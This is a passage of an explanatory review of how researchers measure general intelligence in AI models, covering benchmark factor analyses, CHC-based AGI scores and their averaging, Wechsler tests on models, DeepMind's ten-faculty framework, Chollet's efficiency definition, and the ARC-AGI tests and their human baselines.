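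*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a larger analysis, again found a strong general factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. The paper treats this result both as strong evidence of a general capability and as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

### Why unrelated abilities can correlate

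Psychologists usually try to test people who are independent of one another and represent a wider population, but language models meet neither condition. Many are adaptations of the same few originals, and most learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Developers also know the popular benchmarks and try to do well on all of them. Above all, newer models tend to be better than older ones, which can make unrelated abilities correlate.

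Suppose a company releases four models a year, and skill at programming is unrelated to skill at translation. Both skills improve by ten points a year because the company spends more on each.

| Year | Programming and translation scores of the four models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35 and 35; 35 and 45; 45 and 35; 45 and 45 |
| 2 | 45 and 45; 45 and 55; 55 and 45; 55 and 55 |
| 3 | 55 and 55; 55 and 65; 65 and 55; 65 and 65 |

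Among models from the same year, the correlation between programming and translation ability is exactly zero. Across all 12 models it is 0.73, and the first component explains 86 per cent of the variance. An analyst who ignored the dates would therefore find a strong general factor in two unrelated skills.

Spearman faced a similar problem with children, who improve at most things as they get older. He solved it with a formula that removes the influence of a third variable. If two abilities correlate with each other at r₁₂ and with age at r₁ and r₂, the remaining correlation is (r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)). In the example, each skill correlates 0.853 with the year of release. Since 0.853 × 0.853 is 0.73, the top of the fraction is zero and the correlation disappears.

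Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation in scores in Krakauer's data, depending on the benchmark. He made a comparable correction by removing a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, but all ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. Models that scored above the trend for their release date on one benchmark therefore usually did so on the others too. Time is also unlikely to explain most of what Ilić and Gignac found, because half of the models in a larger version of their sample appeared on the website within about 100 days of one another.

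Model size is another possible explanation for the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such factors are largely a proxy for size. Across 19 varied tasks from a public leaderboard, he found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. Controlling for size reduced it to 0.48, which is still about as high as in people. Size also accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in the dominant factor, so it is an important but partial explanation.

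Another of Kearns's results casts doubt on a single factor. One factor explained 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variance when he used the raw scores. When he rescaled the scores to allow for guessing at the bottom and the ceiling at the top, three factors replaced it, explaining 41, 37 and 14 per cent, even before he added size to the analysis. The number of general abilities the models appear to have therefore depends partly on the scale the analyst chooses.

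Whether to remove the effects of date and size depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why models differ should keep size in the analysis, because extra parameters may improve many abilities at once. But abilities that share a cause can still be separate. For example, a richer school might have better musicians and better mathematicians because it can pay for more teachers of both.

### What a common factor says about one system

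A strong general factor is useful for prediction. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.73, scores on one account for about 53 per cent of the variation in scores on the other, so a developer can make a reasonable guess at a model's result without running the test. The guess relies on the new model resembling those in the original sample, so it would be much less reliable for a system with a different design or one trained specifically on the first benchmark. Ilić and Gignac's factor also doesn't indicate whether a model has abilities outside the test battery, such as finding its way around a building.

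The factor does not show how capable any system is, because correlations do not depend on the overall level of the scores. If three chatbots scored 1, 2 and 3 per cent on every test in a battery, their scores on any two tests would correlate perfectly and the first component would explain all the variance, even though all three did badly. Adding 90 points to every score would make all three excellent and leave the correlations unchanged. If all three scored 100 per cent on every test, the correlations would be undefined, because the scores would not vary. Researchers have also found general factors in dogs and orangutans, which do not have human-level intelligence.

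Gignac and a colleague, Eva Szodorai, accepted this consequence in 2024. They proposed that AGI should mean the positive manifold, which systems could show at any level of ability, just as people vary in general intelligence. This matches how psychologists use the word "general", but it makes AGI a property of a group of systems, so a single system could not have it.

A system's score on the factor is relative to the other systems in the sample. Krakauer scores his 19 models on a scale from 0 (Llama 2 70B Chat, a Meta model from 2023) to 100 (OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024). A different set of models would move both ends of the scale, and neither end is based on human performance. To place people on the scale, researchers would have to give them the same tests and establish that the tests measure the same abilities in people and models.

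A definition that applies to a single system has to refer to that system's level of performance. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as a system's expected performance across a stated range of tasks, without assuming that a single underlying ability produces it. They add that the average is not enough, because one system may fail on easy tasks while another with the same average fails only on hard ones. Their definition would still apply if every correlation between tasks were zero. But using it requires choosing and weighting the tasks, and a claim about human-level ability also requires human scores.

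## Test batteries that compare machines with adults

A test battery is a fixed set of tests, each aimed at a different ability. It can supply both the tasks and the human scores, because publishers of human batteries first give the tests to a large sample of people so that examiners can later compare one person's results with the sample's. Two groups of AI researchers have adapted this approach to machines. In October 2025, one produced a single score for how close a system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In March 2026, the other, at Google DeepMind, proposed comparing systems with adults separately on each of ten faculties.

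### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Designers of intelligence tests usually take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges human abilities in three levels, with general ability, or the g factor, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities such as scanning a picture for a shape at the bottom.

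Psychologists arrived at these levels by applying factor analysis repeatedly. Scores on tests of vocabulary and factual knowledge correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a test of mentally rotating shapes. A cluster like this is evidence for a broad ability, in this case acquired knowledge. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, so the theory places a general factor above them.

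*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities and mentions more than 80 narrow ones, following psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the theory. The 16 include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, reading and writing, several kinds of speed, and abilities that depend on smell, touch and movement.

CHC theory describes how people differ, and machines need not differ in the same ways. Four of its broad abilities did not fit the language models' scores that Ilić and Gignac analysed. For machines, the theory is therefore better supported as a list of abilities to test than as an account of how those abilities are organised.

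### The AGI score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song, McGrew and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory as their list of human cognitive abilities. Their test has ten components, most of which correspond to a broad ability in CHC theory, and each counts for 10 per cent of the total score. They leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than sensors and limbs.

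| Component | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
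| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts on other questions | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Trace a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

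Each component divides into narrower abilities with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and understanding other people's beliefs, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. The adaptation task is an old clinical test in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, told only whether each choice is right. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation. Its 6 points for auditory processing came entirely from transcribing speech and the quality of its voice.

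Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can choose suitable questions, including better ones that appear later, and grade the answers by hand. This makes the score harder to game than a public benchmark's, since a company can't train its model on questions that nobody has chosen yet. But the score is less reliable, because two graders could pick different questions or disagree about whether an answer deserves half a point.

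These scores are out of date, and nobody appears to have published an AGI score for any model after GPT-5. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still used the 2025 figures.

The human standard is also imprecise. A score of 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the battery, which takes more than a degree. One sample question, from a school mathematics contest, asks for the digit sum of the smallest possible b when a, 720 and b are whole numbers in a geometric sequence and a < 720 < b. (The smallest b is 768, so the answer is 21.) Many graduates would fail to solve it, and many have forgotten their calculus or never had a good sense of rhythm. A typical well-educated adult would therefore probably score below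 100 per cent, but how far below is unknown without a human sample. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind list this battery among existing efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance.

### Adding up an uneven profile

Hendrycks and colleagues calculate the total as an ordinary average, so a high score on one ability makes up for a low score on another, even though they compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. They acknowledge that a system could score 90 per cent overall with no long-term memory, and that it would behave like someone with amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

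Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. It uses the power mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For n components with scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit, the average approaches the lowest score in the profile. The table applies these averages to GPT-5's profile, first as published and then with the score for long-term memory storage raised from 0 to 3 out of 10.

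| Way of averaging | GPT-5 as published | With storage at 3 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 57% | 60% |
| Power mean with p = 0.5 | 49% | 57% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% |

A modest improvement in one component raises the arithmetic mean by 3 points and the geometric mean by 54. Neither change seems the right size. A system that can't remember the previous day loses only a few points under the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean gives GPT-5 the same score as a system that gets zero on everything.

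Fourati solves this by averaging AGIₚ over the whole range of p from −1 to 1, which means dividing the area under its curve by 2. GPT-5 scores 24 per cent and GPT-4 scores 7. The GPT-5 figure is based on a total of 58 per cent, but the published profile adds up to 57, which gives about 23. The measure still penalises a single zero heavily. A system with perfect scores on nine components and zero on the tenth would have an arithmetic mean of 90 per cent but score less than 40 on Fourati's scale, because the zero brings AGIₚ close to 0 for almost all negative values of p.

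The treatment of zero scores also affects the results. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that the formulas work, which raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 16 per cent. Replacing the zero with 1 per cent would raise it to about 39 per cent. The result therefore depends on the smallest ability the test can detect, which nobody has measured.

In support of the measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24 per cent is close to the 10 to 18 per cent that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. GPT-4's 7 per cent is similarly close to its 6 per cent on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only two models and percentages on different tests have no common unit. A harder set of puzzles would have changed how closely the scores matched.

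Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses depends on the task. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, give one example where they can and one where they can't. Someone who forgets to do things at the right time can compensate by planning carefully, but excellent spatial reasoning won't help a driver who has never learned to work the controls. No single value of p can suit both cases, so anyone who computes a total for general intelligence is assuming a certain mixture of tasks, even if they don't state it.

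Weighting the ten components equally involves a similar assumption. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together make up 30 per cent of the AGI score, and they were GPT-5's three best components. Someone could reasonably combine them into one "acquired knowledge" component and weight the resulting eight equally, which would lower GPT-5's total from 57 to 47 per cent. Within the components, transcribing speech counts four times as much as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights would be reasonable.

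Even so, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, CHC theory has the advantage of fixing the domains before anyone sees the results, so a developer can't declare success based only on the domains where a system does well. The paper also argues that researchers should disclose the choices the theory leaves to them. These choices affect the percentage more than they affect whether a system counts as AGI, because the definition requires a full score in every domain. GPT-5, for example, fails under any weighting that includes long-term memory.

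### Machines on a human intelligence test

The simplest way to compare a machine with people is to give it a test that many people have already taken. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used intelligence test for adults. They converted the questions into text and images, and clinical psychologists marked the answers by the usual rules. They had to leave out the tasks that require drawing or handling blocks, so they could not score processing speed.

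Wechsler scores have a human average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Three of the six models, all from around 2024, show the pattern:

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

All six models did better than 99 per cent of people on working memory, but five did worse than 99 per cent of people on perceptual reasoning, which involves completing visual patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture. Averaging again hides such a weakness, even with scores based on real human norms. GPT-4o's three scores average 116, well above the human mean, although hardly anyone with its perceptual score would manage everyday visual tasks without help.

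The test was too easy for the models in some areas and too hard in others, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built a new one with a much wider range of difficulty. For example, the human test stops at strings of eight or nine items, while theirs goes up to 1,600. They gave it to six Gemini models, and the table shows the first and last released.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
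| Balancing scales, described in words | 46% | 97% |
| Balancing scales, shown in pictures | 31% | 97% |
| Completing visual patterns | 29% | 80% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53% | 80% |

In the table, scores on the picture version of the scales problem caught up with those on the verbal version, and scores on the missing-part test rose by 27 points, mostly in the last three models. These results don't support a conclusion as strong as the paper's, which is that the models' ability to organise what they see is largely stagnant and that more data and computing power may not fix it. The gains also suggest that GPT-5's AGI score of 57 per cent, which included no points for visual reasoning, understates what later models can do.

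But the new test no longer has human norms, because Galatzer-Levy and colleagues scaled it against other models. An adult might find 95 per cent of the missing parts or only 70, so nobody can tell whether a model that finds 80 per cent performs at human level.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, who include Galatzer-Levy, would collect new human scores on new tasks. They drew their list of faculties from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models. Eight of the faculties are basic:

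- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

They say each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible, stay private, and pass an independent audit. Every faculty also needs tasks in several formats and at several levels of difficulty, including some that people find easy and machines find hard. Adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions. The system's result on each faculty would be the percentage of these adults that it outperforms.

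| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Components only one of them scores separately | Mathematics, speed | Attention, metacognition, executive functions, social cognition |
| Questions | Chosen by whoever does the grading | Private and independently checked |
| Human comparison | An idealised well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults |
| Result | One percentage and a profile | A percentile on each faculty |
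| Threshold | 100% | None fixed, but the median and the 99th percentile serve as markers |
| Systems scored | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None |

Some of the differences are smaller than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues test planning and the understanding of other people's beliefs, but count both as reasoning. Burnell and colleagues want researchers to measure speed on every task, but don't treat it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They leave out creativity because they think it is too hard to judge objectively. They also leave out how a system tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do.

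Reporting a separate percentile for each faculty avoids weighting the faculties against one another, but the abilities within each faculty still need weights. A score for memory, for example, has to combine memory for facts, events, skills and intentions, and the proposal does not specify how.

### Which adults, and how many of them

Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. Most adults would not meet that standard, though the description could suggest that a typical adult would. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a person's chance of scoring above the median on all of them would be one half to the tenth power, or about 1 in 1,000. Human abilities correlate, so the real chance is higher. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, it is exactly 1 in 11. On the same assumptions,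 about 1 person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

A machine could therefore fall short of the all-round median while being more balanced than most of the people it is compared with. The all-round median may still be the right standard, since society includes people who are good at each task. But it is a standard for replacing a varied group of people, which is harder than matching one ordinary person.

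Comparing machines with skilled adults can make a test much harder to pass. DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" framework used this comparison, calling a system "competent" if it matched the median skilled adult and "expert" if it reached their 90th percentile. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd defends this choice on the ground that employers hire specialists rather than people picked at random. A system that writes legal contracts better than most adults may still be worse at it than nearly every lawyer. However, no human is skilled at everything, so a machine that matched the specialists in every field would have a wider range of skills than any person.

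A third option is to use a group's combined result. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes that people with no prior training can solve all of them. This means that each puzzle was solved by some of the people who tried it, but the average individual solved only about 60 per cent. A system that solved 70 per cent could therefore be accurately described as above human level if compared with the average person, or below it if compared with the group.

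These differences come from deliberate choices that researchers can state. Small samples cause a different problem. In a sample of 100 adults, only one person lies above the 99th percentile, so the threshold would depend on how well that person happened to perform that day.

### A contest for missing tests

When Burnell and colleagues published their framework, they said that good tests already existed for parts of perception, problem solving and knowledge of the world. The gaps were largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind therefore held a contest from 17 March to 16 April 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, with a track for each of these five faculties. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes: $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and four grand prizes of $25,000.

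One of the winners in the executive functions track was Turn Bench, a set of simple games by a two-person team. One member, the blogger zxsimon, explains in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that a complicated game such as chess tests too many things at once, so each game should have an obvious best strategy that depends on a particular ability. A player who misses that strategy reveals a specific weakness.

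In the farm games, the player can either gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may have to abandon the original plan. In one game, a Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a mistake but kept building. In the battle games, creatures have hidden strengths and weaknesses against each other, and the player must find good match-ups and notice when they change. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but spent about ten more turns rediscovering worse ones.

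Both failures resemble problems psychologists look for in people, such as difficulty switching plans. They come from individual games played by fairly small models, so they illustrate what the test can detect but not the limits of AI systems in general.

The human baseline was five people, who all found the games trivial. This shows that the instructions make sense and the games are not absurdly difficult, but five people are too few to show how a machine ranks among adults. Even if all five had won every game, the result would be only weak evidence about other adults. If just 55 per cent of adults could win every game, five randomly chosen adults would all do so about 1 time in 20. zxsimon also doubts that good results would carry over to practical work, because the games don't closely resemble real tasks and come with no evidence that scores stay similar when the wording changes.

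As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the representative human baseline that the framework requires, or a profile of any real system on all ten faculties. The three profiles in the original proposal describe hypothetical systems.

### From faculties to jobs

If such a profile existed and showed a system at the 30th percentile for attention, an employer would want to know which tasks the system was likely to get wrong. Burnell and colleagues expect each faculty to matter for some kind of work. They suggest, for instance, that a system with poor planning would struggle with long projects, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these links. They recommend that anyone deciding whether to use a system in a particular job test it on that job.

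Prunty and colleagues have gone furthest towards connecting the two. They began with 18 cognitive capabilities and had two language models rate how much of each one a test question requires, on a scale from 0 to 5. The two models hardly agreed about attention and about remembering to do things later, so the researchers dropped both. Difficult questions tended to require many capabilities at once, which made the capabilities hard to tell apart, so the researchers had to merge the remaining 16 into eight groups. The same problem may make it difficult to build a battery in which each test measures a single faculty.

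They then estimated the abilities of six AI systems from their answers to about 19,500 questions. All six had similar profiles, strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions and in reasoning about tools and objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six, stood out mainly for planning and combining information, while its knowledge and language were much like the others'.

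For the other half of the comparison, 410 workers in six kinds of job described what their work requires. Each chose five important activities, such as solving problems or checking results, and for each activity divided 100 points among the five capabilities that an imaginary robot helper would need most. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and practical know-how were important for nearly every activity. Activities differed mostly in which other capabilities they needed, such as social understanding for dealing with clients.

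Combining the two sets of results gives each system a suitability score for each activity. The score ranks systems and activities against each other, and is not the probability that a system will do the work well. The workers said how important a capability was but not how much of it the job demands, so a system could score high and still have less of a capability than the job requires. The researchers also did not profile any people on the same questions or check the scores against how well the systems performed in the jobs. They recommend using the method to decide which uses of AI are worth a trial.

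## Generalisation as a criterion

A test battery covers only the kinds of task its designers thought to include, and any real job eventually involves tasks of other kinds. Many researchers therefore treat generalisation as the central criterion for general intelligence. Generalisation means performing well in situations that differ from those a system learned from. To score it, researchers have to decide how different the new situations should be and find out how well people perform when situations differ that much.

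### Distance from what was learned

Psychologists first studied generalisation between stimuli that differed only slightly. In experiments in the 1950s, pigeons learned to peck at a disc lit in one colour to get food. The experimenters then lit the disc in other colours and counted the pecks. The pigeons pecked less the further the new colour was from the original. Psychologists call the curve of pecks against colour a generalisation gradient.

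In 1987 the American psychologist Roger Shepard showed that much of the difference in generalisation curves between kinds of stimulus came from how researchers measured the distance between stimuli. The same change in wavelength can be obvious in one part of the spectrum and hard to see in another. Shepard used data on how often people or animals confused each pair of stimuli, and arranged the stimuli as points in a space with easily confused pairs close together. He plotted a dozen sets of results against distance in this space, including pigeons' responses to colours and people's confusions of speech sounds, and they all followed roughly the same curve. The probability of treating a new stimulus like the old one is about e^(−λd), where d is the distance between them and λ sets the steepness. If a given distance halves the probability, twice that distance reduces it to a quarter.

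Shepard also offered an explanation. Suppose a bird discovers that a berry of a certain size is edible. Edible berries cover some range of sizes, but the bird doesn't know how wide the range is or where in it this berry falls. If the range is s millimetres wide, the chance that it also includes a berry d millimetres larger is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. Averaging this chance over all the widths the bird considers possible gives a nearly exponential curve under many different assumptions. The argument doesn't depend on the learner having a brain, so it should apply to any sensible learner, including a machine.

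However, two situations that look almost identical to people can be very different for a machine. In 2013 researchers altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people could not see the change, and an image-recognition network classified it as an ostrich. Such differences make it hard to build a test that is equally far from what people and machines have learned.

Machine-learning researchers usually measure generalisation by setting aside part of their data before training and testing the system on it afterwards. Because both parts come from the same source, a good result shows that the system can handle more examples of the same kind, but not that it can handle a new kind of problem.

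### Transfer from one problem to another

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, which is using earlier learning on a similar task, from far transfer, which is using it on a task that looks very different. The boundary is vague, but people are much worse at far transfer. Around 1980, for example, a student known as S. F. practised recalling sequences of digits for more than 230 hours and raised his digit span from 7 to 79. He was a keen runner and memorised many of the digits as running times. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could repeat about six.

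Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published the best-known experiments on far transfer in 1980 and 1983. They asked students how a doctor could use rays to treat a stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 10 per cent of students thought of it unaided.

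Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so the general sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. The story contains the solution to the tumour problem, but only about 30 per cent of the students who read it solved the problem. When the experimenters told them that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75 per cent. Most students could use what they had read a few minutes earlier but did not think to. Students who had compared two such stories were about twice as likely to transfer the solution without a hint.

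A machine that solved 30 per cent of such problems without a hint would match the students, but it would look like a poor generaliser to anyone who assumes that humans transfer ideas easily, as people who set standards for AI often do. Researchers therefore have to measure human performance on the same task and under the same conditions, including any hints. They also need new problems, since the tumour problem and its answer probably appear many times in a language model's training data.

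### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made generalisation part of a formal definition of intelligence. He objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, because developers can achieve almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. A chess program's skill doesn't support the same conclusion, because it may come from the intelligence of its programmers.

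Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to a system's score. The score is the average contribution over a stated range of tasks, with more weight on tasks that matter more.

Skill is how well the system performs after training. Chollet measures the other quantities using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. To measure priors, he considers the shortest program that does the task well enough and calculates what share of its information the system has before it starts to learn the task. If that program is 1,000 bits long, but only 800 more bits are needed to produce it from what is already in the system, the system's priors are 0.2.

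Experience is the amount of relevant information that the system receives during training and has not already absorbed. A system that needs the same lesson five times therefore accumulates more experience than one that needs it once.

Generalisation difficulty is how much the solution needed in new situations differs from the simplest one that works in training, allowing for what the system already knew. Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. A learner sees that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the one at 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that numbers above zero are true, but it fails if the next point, at −0.1, is also true. A learner that remembered both examples and copied the answer from the nearer one would get it right, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. Keeping the examples takes more storage than the simple rule, but it prepares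 the learner for cases where the rule fails.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its skill is multiplied by 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The second needs experience of 1.8, so its skill is multiplied by 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8), or 0.25. On this task, the first system is four times as intelligent as the second. A third system that already knew how to play would have a generalisation difficulty close to zero and score almost nothing, however well it played.

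This last result makes Chollet's criterion very different from the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives a system credit for what it already knows. An employer may well prefer an experienced accountant to a quick learner with no training. Chollet's definition is for someone who wants to know how a system will cope when the work changes.

The measure also answers the objection that the Atari comparison between people and the Deep Q-Network ignored people's years of earlier experience, by counting that experience as priors. However, nobody can compute the full score for a real person or machine, because no general procedure can calculate algorithmic complexity. Researchers can only approximate the score, for example by choosing tasks that require little prior knowledge and giving everyone the same few examples.

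Chollet does not think that human intelligence is general in an absolute sense. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest route through the same points. He therefore argues that a measure of human-like intelligence should cover the tasks people can learn, rather than all conceivable tasks.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

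Chollet designed a test along these lines, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees about three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule, such as extending every line until it hits an obstacle, and applies it to a new grid. Every cell of the answer must be correct. The puzzles avoid words and cultural symbols, and rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of ideas about objects, goals, numbers and shapes that people seem to have from infancy. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept some of the puzzles private.

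Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and holds annual competitions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner in 2020 solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger helped little. The best competition entry in 2024 scored 53.5 per cent by training its model further on each puzzle's examples during the test. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computation.

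ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. People take about five minutes on a puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The best competition entry in 2025 scored 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25 per cent.

The foundation suspects that part of the rise on both tests comes from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of repetitions could cover most of the kinds of rule in the private puzzles. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those digits stand for in the official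 puzzles. The model had clearly seen ARC material in training, which is unsurprising because many of the puzzles are public. The test does not show how much that material raised its score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with 135 small games, of which 25 are public and 110 private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. The official prompt for AI systems begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and then explains only how to reply. The player has to experiment, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to do it. (Exploring without instructions can also be a sign of curiosity.)

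The games wait for the player's move, so quick reflexes don't help. Each has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers checked that random play would almost never solve a level beyond the first. They also had a practical test of novelty, based on the same idea as Chollet's formula. Two games were probably too similar if a single program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

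The foundation scores players by the number of actions they take, since a player who needs fewer actions has learned from less experience. For each level, it divides the human baseline number of actions by the system's number and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. If it takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. The designers squared the ratio because they thought half marks too generous for a system that needs twice as many actions as a person.

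A system that beats the baseline can score up to 115 per cent on a level, which can make up for a slightly weak result on another. Later levels count more. In a six-level game the weights run from 1 to 6, so the first level is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21. A game's score is capped at the completed levels' share of the total weight, so a system that fails only the last of six levels can score at most 15/21, or 71 per cent.

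To save money, the foundation stops an AI system on its official leaderboard once it has taken five times as many actions as humans need for a level. A system that needed 100 actions on a level humans finish in 10 would be stopped at 50 and score zero, so the 1 per cent score in the example can't occur on that leaderboard. A completed level scores at least (1/5)², or 4 per cent.

### Which people set the baseline

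The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. It paid each person $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per game finished. About ten people tried each game, each of them only once. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed every level, and on that basis it describes the benchmark as 100 per cent solvable by humans.

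As with ARC-AGI-2, this is true of people as a group but not of individuals. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Players finished 145 of the 342 games they started, or 42 per cent. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who played another did.

The first baseline was the second-best player on each level. Beating it would have meant outperforming nearly everyone in a group of about ten, which is much harder than matching a typical person. The baseline also depended heavily on luck. In at least one level, players had to choose early without knowing which option led to the shortest solution, so a lucky guess could set a standard that better reasoning could not reach. By April 2026 the foundation had switched to the median player and raised the cap on each level's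 score from 100 to 115 per cent.

The choice of baseline can greatly affect a machine's score. Suppose the second-best player takes 10 actions, the median player 14 and a machine 20. The machine scores 25 per cent against the second-best player and 49 per cent against the median player. In practice, ARC Prize found that its two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

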